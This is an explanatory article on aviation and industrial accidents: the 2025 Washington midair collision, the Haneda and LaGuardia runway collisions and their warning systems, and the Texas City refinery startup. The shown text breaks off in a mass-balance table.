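The first of two transmissions that might have corrected the instructor was the original traffic call. The word "circling" is on the tower's recording but not on the helicopter's cockpit recording. The crew had been complaining about poor reception, and they heard something like "for runway three three". That still gave them the runway number, but the instructor had to work out for himself that an airplane landing there would cross his route.

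The second came 17 seconds before the collision, when the controller said, "PAT two five pass behind that C-R-J." One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking and blocked everything between "PAT" and "C-R-J". The instructor replied that he had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation, and the controller approved it.

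That reply omitted the instruction to pass behind, so it was not a readback. It did answer the question the controller had asked three seconds earlier, whether PAT25 had the CRJ in sight, so the missing readback was easy to overlook. The controller had no equipment to alert him that another transmission had blocked his.

The crews of the jet and the helicopter, PAT25, could not hear each other. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and all the crews could hear him, but airplane crews replied on one frequency and helicopter crews on another. On a shared frequency, PAT25's crew would have heard the jet's crew accept runway 33, and the jet's crew would have heard the helicopter's crew report their position on the river. Pilots saw advantages in separate frequencies, which reduced congestion and spared them irrelevant calls. Merging the frequencies would also make blocked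 transmissions more likely, so the NTSB asked the FAA to study a shared frequency and to introduce technology that warns people when two transmissions overlap.

### An altimeter that read low

The helicopter route had a maximum altitude of 200 feet at the point of the collision, but the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Homendy said the helicopter crew's barometric altimeter had probably been reading about 100 feet too low. It would then have shown roughly 180 feet, and the crew would have believed they were within the limit.

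Investigators found no sign that the altimeter was broken. A barometric altimeter works out height from air pressure, and both the downwash from a helicopter's rotor and external fuel tanks, which this helicopter was carrying, disturb the pressure at its sensors. The resulting errors can add to those the instrument is permitted to have. Routine ground checks missed the problem because mechanics and pilots do them before the rotor is turning. Three other helicopters in the same battalion had the same 100-foot discrepancy.

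About four minutes before the collision, the pilot said that they were at 300 feet and the instructor answered that he had her at 400. Each had a separate altimeter. They may have looked at different moments, and investigators heard no discussion of a faulty instrument on the recording. The helicopter also had a radar altimeter, which measures height above the surface by timing a radio echo. Its recorded readings in the last 15 seconds were between 266 and 281 feet. The crew therefore had a better figure available, but pilots normally fly charted altitudes by the barometric altimeter because charts give them as heights above sea level.

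The altitude error mattered, but a perfect altimeter would not have made the route safe. A helicopter flying at exactly 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and even closer if it flew further west, towards the middle of the river. Army and FAA standards allow pilots to be 100 feet too high or too low. Of the 523 flights investigators analysed on that stretch of the route, 260 went above the altitude limit at some point.

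Three pilots from the battalion said they had assumed that staying below the charted altitude kept them clear of airliners. The FAA said it had not designed the routes to provide that separation.

### The tower's alert and the jet's

The tower's radar-based conflict alert activated 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter and responded about six seconds later. He told investigators that PAT25 had looked "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. FAA rules called for him to warn both crews at once, giving each the other's position and an action such as a turn or climb. Instead he asked PAT25's crew whether they had the CRJ in sight.

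The central mistake in the tower was the controller's use of a pilot's report to settle a conflict that radar had detected, when the pilot's mistaken belief was part of what had caused it. A crew watching the wrong jet would say it had the traffic in sight as readily as a crew watching the right one. If the controller had said that the traffic was at ten o'clock and a mile away, the instructor would have known where to look and might have realised his mistake.

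The controller's workload and the design of the alert system help explain why he asked the easier question. He was handling 12 aircraft and had taken part in 29 transmissions in two minutes. He was also doing two jobs, although there were enough staff to split them. Conflict alerts were audible behind 18 controller transmissions in the previous half hour, and research that Homendy cited estimates that 81 to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. The system uses three methods to detect conflicts but presents every alert in the same way, so he could not tell from the alert that this one was urgent.

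The jet's TCAS also detected the helicopter and announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was at roughly 450 feet. The jet was already too low for a resolution advisory, which TCAS does not issue below 900 feet in a descent. The designers of TCAS set that limit partly to stop aircraft waiting on the ground from triggering advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which weakens that reason, but according to the NTSB nobody has changed the limit.

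The traffic advisory, as usual, only required the crew to look for the other aircraft, and both pilots were busy. The captain was turning onto the final approach by eye, and the first officer had to watch a departing airplane. If he had glanced at his display, he would have seen a symbol showing the helicopter a mile ahead and 200 feet below, but through the window its lights were hard to tell from the city's.

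The radio calls the crew could hear were more reassuring. The controller had meant to tell them about the helicopter, but other tasks got in the way and he never did. But they could hear him ask PAT25 whether it had the CRJ in sight, about a second before the TCAS alert, and approve visual separation a few seconds after it. If they were listening, they had reason to think the helicopter was avoiding them. They didn't discuss the alert or the radio calls, so how much they took in is unknown. They pulled the nose up about one second before impact.

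### What ADS-B In might have changed

ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's satellite position at least once a second, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft and shows them to the pilot. Since 2020 the United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, but it has not required ADS-B In. The NTSB simulated the warnings the two crews might have received with ADS-B In, and with ACAS Xa in place of TCAS.

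| Seconds before impact | Warning | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Jet, ADS-B In: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | Simulated |
| 48 | Helicopter, tablet with ADS-B In: visual and spoken alert | Simulated |
| 35 | Jet, ADS-B In: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | Simulated |
| About 27 | Jet, ACAS Xa: traffic advisory | Simulated |
| 26 | Tower: conflict alert | Real |
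| 19 | Jet, TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | Real |

The 59-second figure depends on equipment that the jet could not have had, because regulators had not approved any ADS-B In product for that model. It also depends on the jet receiving the helicopter's position, which the helicopter was not broadcasting, although its crew had switched on the transponder mode that should have done so. Someone had set up the transponder wrongly, probably when installing it in 2023. The jet would have needed either a working transmitter on the helicopter or a ground station to relay the helicopter's radar position, a service that the US system offers.

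The simulation's main limitation is that it shows when the crew would have been alerted, but not how they would have responded. City lights surrounded the helicopter until about ten seconds before impact, so the jet's pilots might not have seen it even if they had looked in the right direction. In its guidance, the FAA also tells pilots not to deviate from a clearance on the basis of an ADS-B In display. Still, the jet's pilots would have known where the danger was and had almost a minute to question the controller or abandon the landing.

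The 48-second figure overstates the likely benefit of the equipment, because the helicopter crew already had it. Both pilots had tablets with a traffic application, and data from one tablet shows it was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver during the flight, so the simulated alert may actually have appeared on it. But pilots usually strapped their tablets to a thigh, and Army crews said they rarely looked at them on these low routes. Their helmets did not play the tablets' audio, so they would not have heard a spoken alert over the helicopter's noise.

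A command to maneuver would have been more useful than either alert. When the NTSB modified ACAS Xa in simulation to allow these commands, called resolution advisories, down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, cut the risk by more than half without that change. Neither was an option in 2025, because the helicopter standard was still a draft and no airline was flying with ACAS Xa. Allowing commands so close to the ground could bring back the nuisance advisories that the height limit was meant to prevent, and the NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether lowering the limit is feasible.

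### The dispute over remedies

The NTSB placed most of the blame on the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review it and relying too heavily on visual separation. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower's workload and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army.

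The FAA had closed that stretch of the helicopter route in March 2025. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), it said in May 2026 that it had also stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports. Controllers there must now use radar to keep them apart, horizontally or vertically. This most directly fixes what went wrong, because a controller can no longer waive the required distance on the word of a pilot who is looking at the wrong aircraft. It needs no new equipment, but it brings back the delays that visual separation was meant to avoid.

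ADS-B In has been harder to settle. The NTSB wants it, with audible alerts, on every aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is compulsory. In September, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the board had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses as "unacceptable", including the one on ADS-B In. That rating can mean that the FAA disagrees, that its alternative falls short or that it is too slow, so the FAA did not necessarily refuse all 11 recommendations. Homendy had already called in July for all 50 recommendations to be adopted and, AVweb reported, described further delay as an "unacceptable risk to public safety".

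For years the FAA encouraged airlines to install ADS-B In without requiring it, and in November 2024, two months before the collision, it told the NTSB that the existing rules were adequate. But after the collision, one of its senior officials testified in favour of a requirement. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July 2026 that the agency could act alone but would prefer direction from Congress. By September the agency still had not indicated whether it would write a rule. It pointed instead to its directive on keeping helicopters and airplanes apart and to its reviews of helicopter routes, which were finished in four cities and under way in six.

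The military objects mainly to ADS-B Out, whose signals are largely unencrypted and used by public flight-tracking apps. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, argued that regular broadcasts from fighters, bombers and classified aircraft would reveal operational plans and habits to adversaries. That concern is serious for a bomber, but it doesn't apply to fitting a receiver, which broadcasts nothing. Who decides which flights are sensitive also matters. The Army treated PAT25's flight as sensitive because of its route and landing sites, even though it was a routine test of a pilot's skills.

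The Army's investigation, released in October 2026, supports part of the NTSB's case. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", AviationPros reported. He recommended ADS-B In receivers for all Army flights over heavily built-up areas, and the use of ADS-B Out around Washington and the busiest airports. The Army has since ordered checks of the transponder settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters. Senator Cruz, who leads the Senate's side of the negotiations, said that having both technologies in place would have saved 67 lives, which is possible but not shown by the NTSB's simulations.

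The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would require ADS-B In and allow aircraft to stop broadcasting only on "sensitive government missions". The bill failed in the House in February 2026, when the vote of 264 to 133 fell one short of the two-thirds required under the House's fast-track procedure. In April the House voted 396 to 10 to pass its own bill, the ALERT Act, which would leave more of the ADS-B standards to the FAA and give the military wider exemptions.

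On 17 November 2026, AVweb reported, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle on the civil provisions. Aircraft with ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In. The pilots' union ALPA wants ADS-B In built into the cockpit, with alerts that crews can see and hear. The tablets in PAT25 went unheard, which is a good argument for that. The committees had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and Congress had not passed a final law. If Congress does not pass one before its term ends in January 2027, lawmakers will have to start again.

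A day after the agreement, the National Academies published a review that Congress had commissioned. According to UA.News, the review found that some of the weaknesses behind the collision persist, and it made 25 recommendations. The academies recommended speeding up work on collision avoidance systems for helicopters, requiring their installation once regulators have certified them, and prioritizing ADS-B In for aircraft without such a system. They also recommended considering whether routine military training flights could be moved to another time, place or route, or replaced with simulator sessions.

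## Two runway collisions: Haneda in 2024 and LaGuardia in 2026

The controllers at Haneda, in Tokyo, and at LaGuardia, in New York, had the ground radar that Tenerife lacked, as well as software meant to warn them when two aircraft or vehicles were about to use the same runway. On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landing at Haneda struck a coast guard turboprop that had entered the runway without permission. Five of the six people on the smaller aircraft died. The software displayed a warning for more than a minute, but nobody in the tower acted on it. On 22 March 2026 a regional jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck that the controller had just cleared to cross the runway, and both of the jet's pilots died. The software there gave no warning.

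### How surface surveillance works

LaGuardia's system, ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X), combines surface radar with signals from transponders and ADS-B and shows the result on a map in the tower, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). The radar detects anything that reflects a radio pulse well enough, and a transponder, if the aircraft or vehicle has one, identifies it.

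Transponder signals also give a position, by a method called multilateration. Receivers around the airport pick up the same signal at slightly different times. For two receivers at distances d₁ and d₂ from the aircraft,

d₁ − d₂ = c × (t₁ − t₂)

where c is the speed of light and t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times. A difference of 100 nanoseconds means that the aircraft is about 30 metres closer to one receiver than to the other. This puts it somewhere on a curve, and a third receiver gives a second curve that crosses the first.

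The software then has to work out which reports belong to the same object. It projects where each object should be by the next report and matches new reports to those projections. A series of matched reports is a *track*, and it gives the object's speed and direction. To predict a collision where two paths cross, the software can divide distance by speed, as TCAS does, and compare the times at which the two objects will reach the crossing point. A jet that is 4,400 feet away and moving at 130 knots, or about 220 feet per second, arrives in 20 seconds. A truck standing still has no arrival time, even if its driver has just received permission to cross, because ASDE-X tracks movement and does not receive spoken clearances. (Developers are working on software that does.)

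The same tracks control the runway entrance lights, which LaGuardia and 19 other US airports have. These red lights run along the taxiway from the hold line, where traffic stops, to the runway. When a jet is about to land or take off, the system automatically turns them on at the equipped intersections. After a landing jet touches down, each set goes out two or three seconds before the jet reaches it, so that traffic can cross promptly behind it. FAA guidance tells pilots to stop at red lights and query the controller even if they have clearance to cross, and lights that are off do not count as clearance.

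The runway entrance lights need a track only for the jet, and they turn red whether or not anyone is waiting. A conflict alert in the tower needs reliable tracks for both the jet and the aircraft or vehicle about to get in its way.

### How the coast guard crew understood "number one"

The coast guard aircraft, a Dash 8, was taking relief supplies to Niigata after the previous day's earthquake on the Noto Peninsula. Its crew were running late because of an electrical fault. The Japan Transport Safety Board has not yet published its final conclusions, but its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) includes transcripts from both cockpits.

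The tower controller cleared the A350 to land on runway 34R at 17:44:56. The coast guard crew first called on that frequency 14 seconds later and had not heard the landing clearance. The controller answered, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is where an aircraft stops before a runway, and "number one" meant the Dash 8 would be first to take off once the A350 had landed. The copilot read back, "To holding point C5," gave the call sign, and added, "Number one, thank you." The controller checked the readback and found it correct.

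The captain then confirmed the instruction to his copilot by saying "Number one" and "C5". He left out "holding point", the words that meant they had to stop. Three seconds later, he asked for a checklist that coast guard crews begin only after they have clearance to enter the runway.

He later told investigators that he remembered the controller saying "line up and wait", the standard instruction to enter a runway and stop there, and then "cleared for takeoff". The recordings contain neither phrase, and no exchange between the tower and the Dash 8 after the readback. As at Tenerife, the readback was correct, so it did not reveal the misunderstanding.

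The captain had some reason for his mistake. Other aircraft were ahead of him on the way to another entrance, C1, but the controller had just sent him to a nearer entrance and called him "number one". He assumed that he had priority because of the relief supplies, which he had mentioned when filing his flight plan. The controller knew about the supplies but had not given the flight priority for them. The Dash 8 was put first because it was smaller and fitted the gap better than a large long-haul jet, which would have left turbulence in the path of the next landing.

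The crew might still have caught the error by looking for landing traffic. They had crossed two other runways on their way from the parking area and checked the approach path aloud both times. The cockpit transcript contains no such check before they entered 34R. Their base had radioed during the checklist, and it called again 13 seconds after they passed the holding point, to discuss where they might borrow a power unit. The JTSB's *Second Progress Report* (2025), published in Japanese, adds several possible influences. The captain may have been tired and had not flown a Dash 8 in the previous 30 days, and the coast guard's Haneda base had no rule against non-essential conversation at critical moments. The board has not yet decided how much each mattered.

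Soon after the accident, Japan's aviation authorities told controllers to stop giving takeoff sequence numbers, then allowed them again in August 2024. Knowing their place in the queue helps crews prepare, so the numbers are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for a clearance.

### A warning that lasted 68 seconds

The Dash 8 passed the holding point at 17:46:13. Seven seconds later, the tower's runway occupancy monitoring system detected that two aircraft were about to occupy the runway. The runway turned yellow on the controllers' surface map, and the labels of both aircraft changed colour. The warning continued for 68 seconds, until one second after the collision. By then the Dash 8 had been standing on the centreline for 40 seconds.

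The tower had 14 displays that could show these warnings, but none of the three controllers whose accounts the JTSB gives recalled seeing one that evening. They had learned to disregard the system, because ordinary, safe traffic could set it off, and so could safety margins in its calculations when only one aircraft was on the runway. Controllers had no rule for responding to a warning, no formal training on the system, and no material explaining what triggered it. One controller, who coordinated the tower's work, normally did not expect to do anything even on seeing a warning. The warnings also made no sound, whereas the equivalent system at New Chitose airport, where the Ministry of Defense runs the tower, had had a three-stage audible alarm since 2013.

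The controller was also busy with a request about later traffic. Two seconds before the Dash 8 passed the holding point, a colleague in the radar room asked for closer spacing between landings that were about 15 minutes away. The controller looked down from the window to the surface map, where the warning was about to appear, to count the departures due at that time. There were many, so the controller refused the request.

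A coordinator in the radar room, who also had a surface map, did notice that the Dash 8 appeared to be entering the runway. The coordinator assumed that the A350 would have to abandon its landing. About 15 seconds before the collision, the coordinator asked the tower over an open line what was happening to the A350. The tower controller looked at the A350, saw a normal approach and did not understand the question.

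This may have been the last good chance to prevent the collision. The A350 was about 100 feet up, and its pilots could probably still have climbed away if the controller had told them to at once. But the coordinator had asked about a change of plan for the A350 without saying why one was expected. If the coordinator had said "There's an aircraft on the runway," the controller would have had the one fact the tower was missing.

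The A350's pilots saw the Dash 8 only when it appeared in their landing lights, almost at the moment of impact. It was dark, and the lights visible from behind the Dash 8 were white, like the runway lights around it. Both pilots were also using head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen in front of them. In March 2025, JTSB investigators put another Dash 8 on a runway at Chubu airport on a moonless night and photographed it from small aircraft on the approach. They repeated the test with red lights and with the Dash 8 parked off the centreline, and are still analysing the results.

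Haneda had stop bars, red lights across the entrance to a runway that controllers switch off to let an aircraft through, but they were out of service for construction work. They would probably have been off anyway, because the airport normally used them only when visibility fell to 600 metres or less, and that evening it was at least 10 kilometres.

*Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026), an editorial in The Japan News, puts too much of the blame on one person by accusing the controller of neglecting the duty to keep takeoffs and landings safe. The JTSB is examining similarities with the near-collision of two Japan Airlines jets in 2001, when controllers had a conflict alert but no rules for responding to it and no explanation of its quirks. Japan's aviation authorities introduced the Haneda system nearly a decade later, again without such rules or an explanation. The tower had a position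 for monitoring aircraft movements, but the person in it normally watched a different runway.

### The clearance to Truck 1

The jet at LaGuardia was a CRJ-900 that Jazz Aviation was flying from Montreal as Air Canada flight 8646. Seven emergency vehicles needed to cross its runway to reach another airplane, whose crew had declared an emergency after two rejected takeoffs. The tower had two controllers, the normal number for that shift. One was coordinating the emergency response, so the other was giving instructions on both the ground and tower frequencies.

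The table follows the NTSB preliminary report and takes 23:37:24 as the time of the collision. Some figures from the investigators' March briefings differ slightly. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026), which drew on those briefings, put the jet at 100 feet when the controller cleared the truck to cross. The preliminary report gives about 130 feet, a difference of roughly two seconds at the jet's rate of descent.

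| Seconds before impact | Jet | Trucks and tower |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | Receives clearance to land, about 5 miles out | |
| 97 | 3.7 nautical miles from the crossing | Truck 7 calls the tower, but another transmission blocks the call |
| 63 | 2.3 nautical miles away | Truck 7 calls again, then arranges for Truck 1 to make the request |
| 40 | 1.5 nautical miles away, at 400 feet | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
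| 33 | At 287 feet | The entrance lights turn red. Truck 1 is standing 460 feet from the runway |
| 28 | | Truck 1 answers, then asks for "Truck 1 and company" to cross at taxiway D |
| 20 | At about 130 feet, 4,400 feet from the crossing | The controller clears them to cross |
| 17 | At 87 feet | Truck 1 reads back the clearance and starts moving |
| 12 | At 30 feet | The controller instructs another airplane, then immediately tells Truck 1 to stop. It keeps accelerating |
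| 7 | The main wheels touch down | Truck 1 crosses the hold line at 24 mph |
| 4 | Braking and reverse thrust begin | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again. It is just over 100 feet from the runway |
| 3 | | The entrance lights go out |
| 2 | The nose wheel touches down | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph, and soon turns left |
| 0 | Collision at about 90 knots | Collision |

Radio congestion made the timing worse. The trucks' first call went out when the jet was more than a minute and a half away. By the time the controller answered, the jet was 20 seconds from the crossing. He approved the trucks' request to cross even though he had cleared the jet to land less than two minutes earlier. Truck 1's crew read the clearance back, which confirmed what he had said but did not catch his mistake in giving it.

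The entrance lights had been red for 13 seconds when the controller gave the clearance. Truck 1's crew therefore had a visual signal to stop and spoken permission to go, much like the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen, and they too followed the controller. The preliminary report does not state why they drove past the lights or whether they noticed them. Truck 1 also had a tablet that showed the positions of the truck, aircraft and other vehicles. It could warn the crew that they were approaching a runway, but not that they were about to hit something.

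News accounts, including Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia’s Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026), reported that the lights were on until about three seconds before impact. They went out on schedule, because the jet was about to reach the intersection. Truck 1 had crossed the hold line four seconds earlier, so the lights going out can't have prompted its crew to start across.

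The controller first called for a stop while Truck 1 was still well short of the runway. Its turret operator, one of the two people aboard, heard "stop stop stop" but did not know whom it was for. The controller had just been talking to another airplane, so the crew had no particular reason to think he was now talking to them. The turret operator understood only after hearing "Truck 1 stop stop stop", and then realised they were already on the runway. The driver of Truck 7 also saw the jet and said "stop stop stop" over the radio, but no recording exists of what the emergency crews said to each other.

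Listeners on a shared frequency often use the call sign to decide whether to pay attention to the rest of a call, but in an emergency people naturally say the urgent word first. A prompt response to the first call would probably have stopped Truck 1 in time, since the truck was travelling at only about 12 mph a moment earlier.

The jet's cockpit recorder picked up the whole exchange, including Truck 1's request and the clearance to cross. Unlike the crews at Washington, these pilots could hear both sides. But they were seconds from landing, and they would have had to recognise that "taxiway D" meant a point on the runway just beyond where they would touch down. The NTSB's timeline records no instruction telling them to abandon the landing.

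### Why the tower heard no alert

None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so ASDE-X had to track them by radar alone. They were waiting close together, and radar cannot reliably separate objects that are very near each other. Their echoes merged and split as they moved. When one echo becomes two, the software cannot determine whether a second vehicle has arrived or one has pulled away from a group, and the speeds it calculates also become unreliable. ASDE-X never established high-confidence tracks for the vehicles. At the time of the collision, it displayed only two targets near where the seven vehicles had gathered. Without a reliable track for Truck 1, it could not compare the truck's path with the jet's.

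It is reasonable for the system to avoid acting on doubtful tracks. If it sounded an alarm whenever an unclear echo near a taxiway might be moving towards a runway, controllers would soon learn to ignore it, as the controllers at Haneda had learned to ignore theirs.

It is less clear that an alert would have prevented the collision. Truck 1 was standing still when it received the clearance, so even a perfect track would not have shown it heading for the runway. It started moving about 17 seconds before impact, and the controller told it to stop perhaps five seconds later, so an alert could have come only those few seconds sooner. The alert would have sounded in the tower, and he would still have had to pass it on by radio. A few seconds might have been enough if he had used them to send the jet around. Still, the missing transponders seem to me a less important cause than the clearance and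 the truck crew's passing the red lights.

At Haneda, the instruments showed the situation correctly, but the people in the tower weren't looking at them. At LaGuardia, the correct information was in the radio traffic, which the warning software could not use. Truck 1's crew had told the controller where they were, that other vehicles were with them and what they wanted to do. An audible alarm and a rule about responding to it might have saved the people at Haneda, but neither would have helped at LaGuardia because the software had not detected a conflict.

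### San Diego in 2023 and Boston in 2026

ASDE-X can work well when it has good tracks. On 11 August 2023, a controller at San Diego cleared a Cessna Citation business jet to land, then told a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 to line up and wait on the same runway. ASDE-X alerted him to the conflict, and he told the Citation's crew to go around. The jet passed about 100 feet above the 737.

The San Diego controller had made much the same mistake as the LaGuardia controller, giving two parties permission to use one runway. But both aircraft at San Diego had transponders, and the 737 was already on the runway, so ASDE-X did not have to predict whether a stationary vehicle was about to move. The margin was still only 100 feet, and a slower response from the controller or the Citation's crew could have led to a collision.

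False warnings can also cause trouble. In a near-collision at Boston in June 2026, an erroneous warning light slowed a takeoff. Controllers often fit a departure into the gap before a landing and rely on the departing crew to start promptly. A false warning can therefore keep an aircraft on the runway longer than the controller allowed. Crews are still right to take the light seriously, as with TCAS advisories.

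### Trackers, alarms and cockpit alerts

In May 2025, ten months before the LaGuardia collision, the FAA advised airports to fit transmitters to vehicles that use runways and taxiways. FODNews lists the notice as *CertAlert 25-01: Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters*. The transmitters broadcast each vehicle's identity and position, so ASDE-X no longer has to tell vehicles in a convoy apart by their radar echoes. CertAlerts are advisory, and LaGuardia's emergency vehicles still had no transmitters in March 2026.

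The vehicles got trackers within weeks of the collision, Fortune (2026) reported at the end of April. Fortune counts 35 airports with ASDE-X, which stand to gain the most because they already have the software to use the signals. Fitting vehicles with transmitters is cheap compared with installing a new surveillance system. But every vehicle that might cross a runway needs one, because the system can still fail to distinguish a vehicle without a transmitter from those around it.

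Japan has concentrated on the controllers. Its aviation authorities have reportedly added an audible alarm to the runway occupancy warning at Haneda. Japan told ICAO that it had strengthened these warnings at its major airports, revised its handbook on radio communication and planned more runway status lights. In a separate paper to ICAO, it said it had created a tower position in April 2025 to coordinate arrivals and departures, and had assigned 52 controllers to seven major airports.

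An audible alarm would have been hard to miss for 68 seconds. But if the system still gives warnings during normal traffic, the sound may annoy controllers without making them trust it, as the nuisance alerts in the Washington tower suggest. The alarm will do more good if designers also reduce false warnings and controllers have a simple rule to follow, such as sending the arriving aircraft around first and investigating afterwards.

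Another approach is to warn the pilots directly. US accident investigators have recommended this since 2000, because an alert in the tower helps only if a controller notices it, decides what to do and gets a message through on the radio. Honeywell, which makes cockpit equipment, has been testing a system called SURF-A (surface alerts) on its own Boeing 757. SURF-A uses ADS-B In to find other traffic on or near the runway, and if a collision looks likely, it warns the pilots aloud and on their displays. Pilots who hear the warning on approach can go around without waiting for the controller.

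SURF-A can detect only traffic that broadcasts its position, so it would have given no warning in either collision. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 reported that the Dash 8 had no ADS-B transmitter, and Truck 1 had none either. A warning might have helped the A350's pilots greatly at Haneda, since the Dash 8 stood on their runway for 40 seconds.

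## Two control rooms: Texas City in 2005 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010

Plant operators usually have more time than runway controllers to sort out conflicting information. On 23 March 2005, a gauge at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, misled control room operators for more than three hours, until a distillation tower overflowed. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, spent much of the evening discussing a correct pressure reading, then explained it away. The blowout that followed killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*.

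The Texas City operators communicated too little to discover that an instrument reading was false, while the Deepwater Horizon crew discussed a correct reading and convinced themselves to dismiss it.

### Why the level appeared to fall

The 170-foot Texas City tower separated raffinate, a mixture of liquid hydrocarbons, into a light and a heavy product. The crew were restarting it after a month of maintenance. Raffinate entered near the middle, and the heavy product was supposed to leave at the bottom, through a valve that led to storage. The board operator, who was running the startup, sat in a control room some 500 feet away. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), his only working gauge of the liquid level covered a five-foot band within the bottom nine feet of the tower.

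The gauge, called a level transmitter, worked by buoyancy. A long weight, the displacer, hung in the liquid, which pushed it upwards with a force of

buoyant force = liquid density × gravity × submerged volume

As the liquid rose, it submerged more of the displacer, and the transmitter converted the growing buoyant force into a level reading. Once the liquid covered the displacer, the submerged volume could no longer increase, so only a change in the liquid's density could change the reading.

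In tests after the accident, a fully covered displacer gave a reading of 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. For a flooded transmitter, therefore,

reading ≈ 100% × specific gravity ÷ 0.705

Raffinate at air temperature has a specific gravity of about 0.67, which gives a transmitter reading of 95%. At 300°F, roughly the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, the specific gravity is about 0.55, which gives 78%. The transmitter did read 78% at 1:04 p.m., equivalent to 7.9 feet of liquid, when the tower held 158 feet.

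Once the liquid rose above nine feet, the transmitter was in effect measuring its temperature instead of its level. The reading fell from 97% at 10 a.m. to 79% at 1 p.m. because the furnace was heating the liquid. The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal for a startup, whereas a reading that stayed at 97% might have made him more suspicious.

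Technicians should have calibrated the transmitter for hot raffinate, but its data sheet was filed in an engineer's office and dated from 1975, when the tower did a different job. Operators had reported before the startup that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until afterwards because the maintenance schedule had too little time left.

The tower also had two high-level alarms. One, which used the transmitter's signal, went off at 3:09 a.m., when the reading passed 72%, and stayed on for the rest of the startup. The operators were used to this. The level had passed that limit 65 times in 19 startups over five years, including this one, because they deliberately kept it high. They knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace, but they knew much less about the danger of too much.

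The second alarm had its own switch and should have sounded at about 78%, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it. The transmitter showed 97% while this alarm stayed silent, so one of the two instruments had to be wrong. But nobody had told the operators where the alarm was set, and the board operator thought its silence confirmed that the level had come down. He also couldn't ask a colleague to check the level by eye, because the sight glass, a window on the side of the tower, had been too dirty to read for years.

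### What the log and the instructions left out

The startup began on the night shift. An experienced operator filled the bottom of the tower from a smaller control room near the unit and stopped when the transmitter read 99%. The true level was already about 13 feet, above the top of its range. He left an hour before his shift ended and did not mark the steps he had completed on the written procedure. The logbook entry said, "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." (ISOM was the unit, and to "pack" equipment was to fill it. A footnote in the Chemical Safety Board's report gives the entry as "Packed raff with raff", which is no clearer.)

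The entry did not include the level, the valve positions or which equipment was full. It also omitted the silent alarm, which nobody had noticed. The day board operator took over from a colleague who had been running two other units and had not filled the tower himself. From the log, he concluded that only the tower contained liquid, when the pipes and heat exchangers did too. In his experience, the level dropped as the pumps moved liquid from the tower into that equipment, so thinking the equipment was empty gave him another reason to believe the falling reading.

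The spoken instructions were worse. The shift directors left a meeting that morning understanding that the startup would not go ahead, because they thought the storage tanks were full. Nobody told the unit's operators, and their supervisor told them to start. The board operator then received instructions by phone and radio about where to send the products. He understood that no *heavy* raffinate should go to storage, so he closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. The operators outside understood that no *light* raffinate should go to its usual tank, so they routed it into the heavy product's pipe.

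Nobody wrote the instruction down, and the board operator and the outside operators were acting on incompatible versions of it. A readback that named the product and the valve would probably have revealed the conflict. It would also have prompted them to ask where the liquid was supposed to go if the valve stayed shut.

### Checking the level against the flows

The board operator had another way to check the level, called a mass balance. Liquid that enters a tower and does not leave must still be inside, so

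rate of accumulation = inflow − outflow

At 10:10 a.m., the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was wrong too. The valve was closed, and the Chemical Safety Board concluded that probably nothing was leaving. But even the displayed figures were enough to show that something was wrong. The tower was 12.5 feet across inside, so each foot of height held about 22 barrels. The level should therefore have been rising by

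(20,000 − 4,100) ÷ 24 hours ÷ 22 barrels per foot ≈ 30 feet an hour

With no outflow, the liquid would rise about 38 feet an hour. The table starts at 9:51, when the feed restarted and the transmitter showed 8.85 feet. It applies both rates from that level, assuming a steady inflow of 20,000 barrels a day.

| Time | Transmitter | Mass balance, displayed flows | Mass balance, no outflow | Investigators' reconstruction |
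|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 52 feet | 63 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 69 feet | 84 feet | 98 feet |
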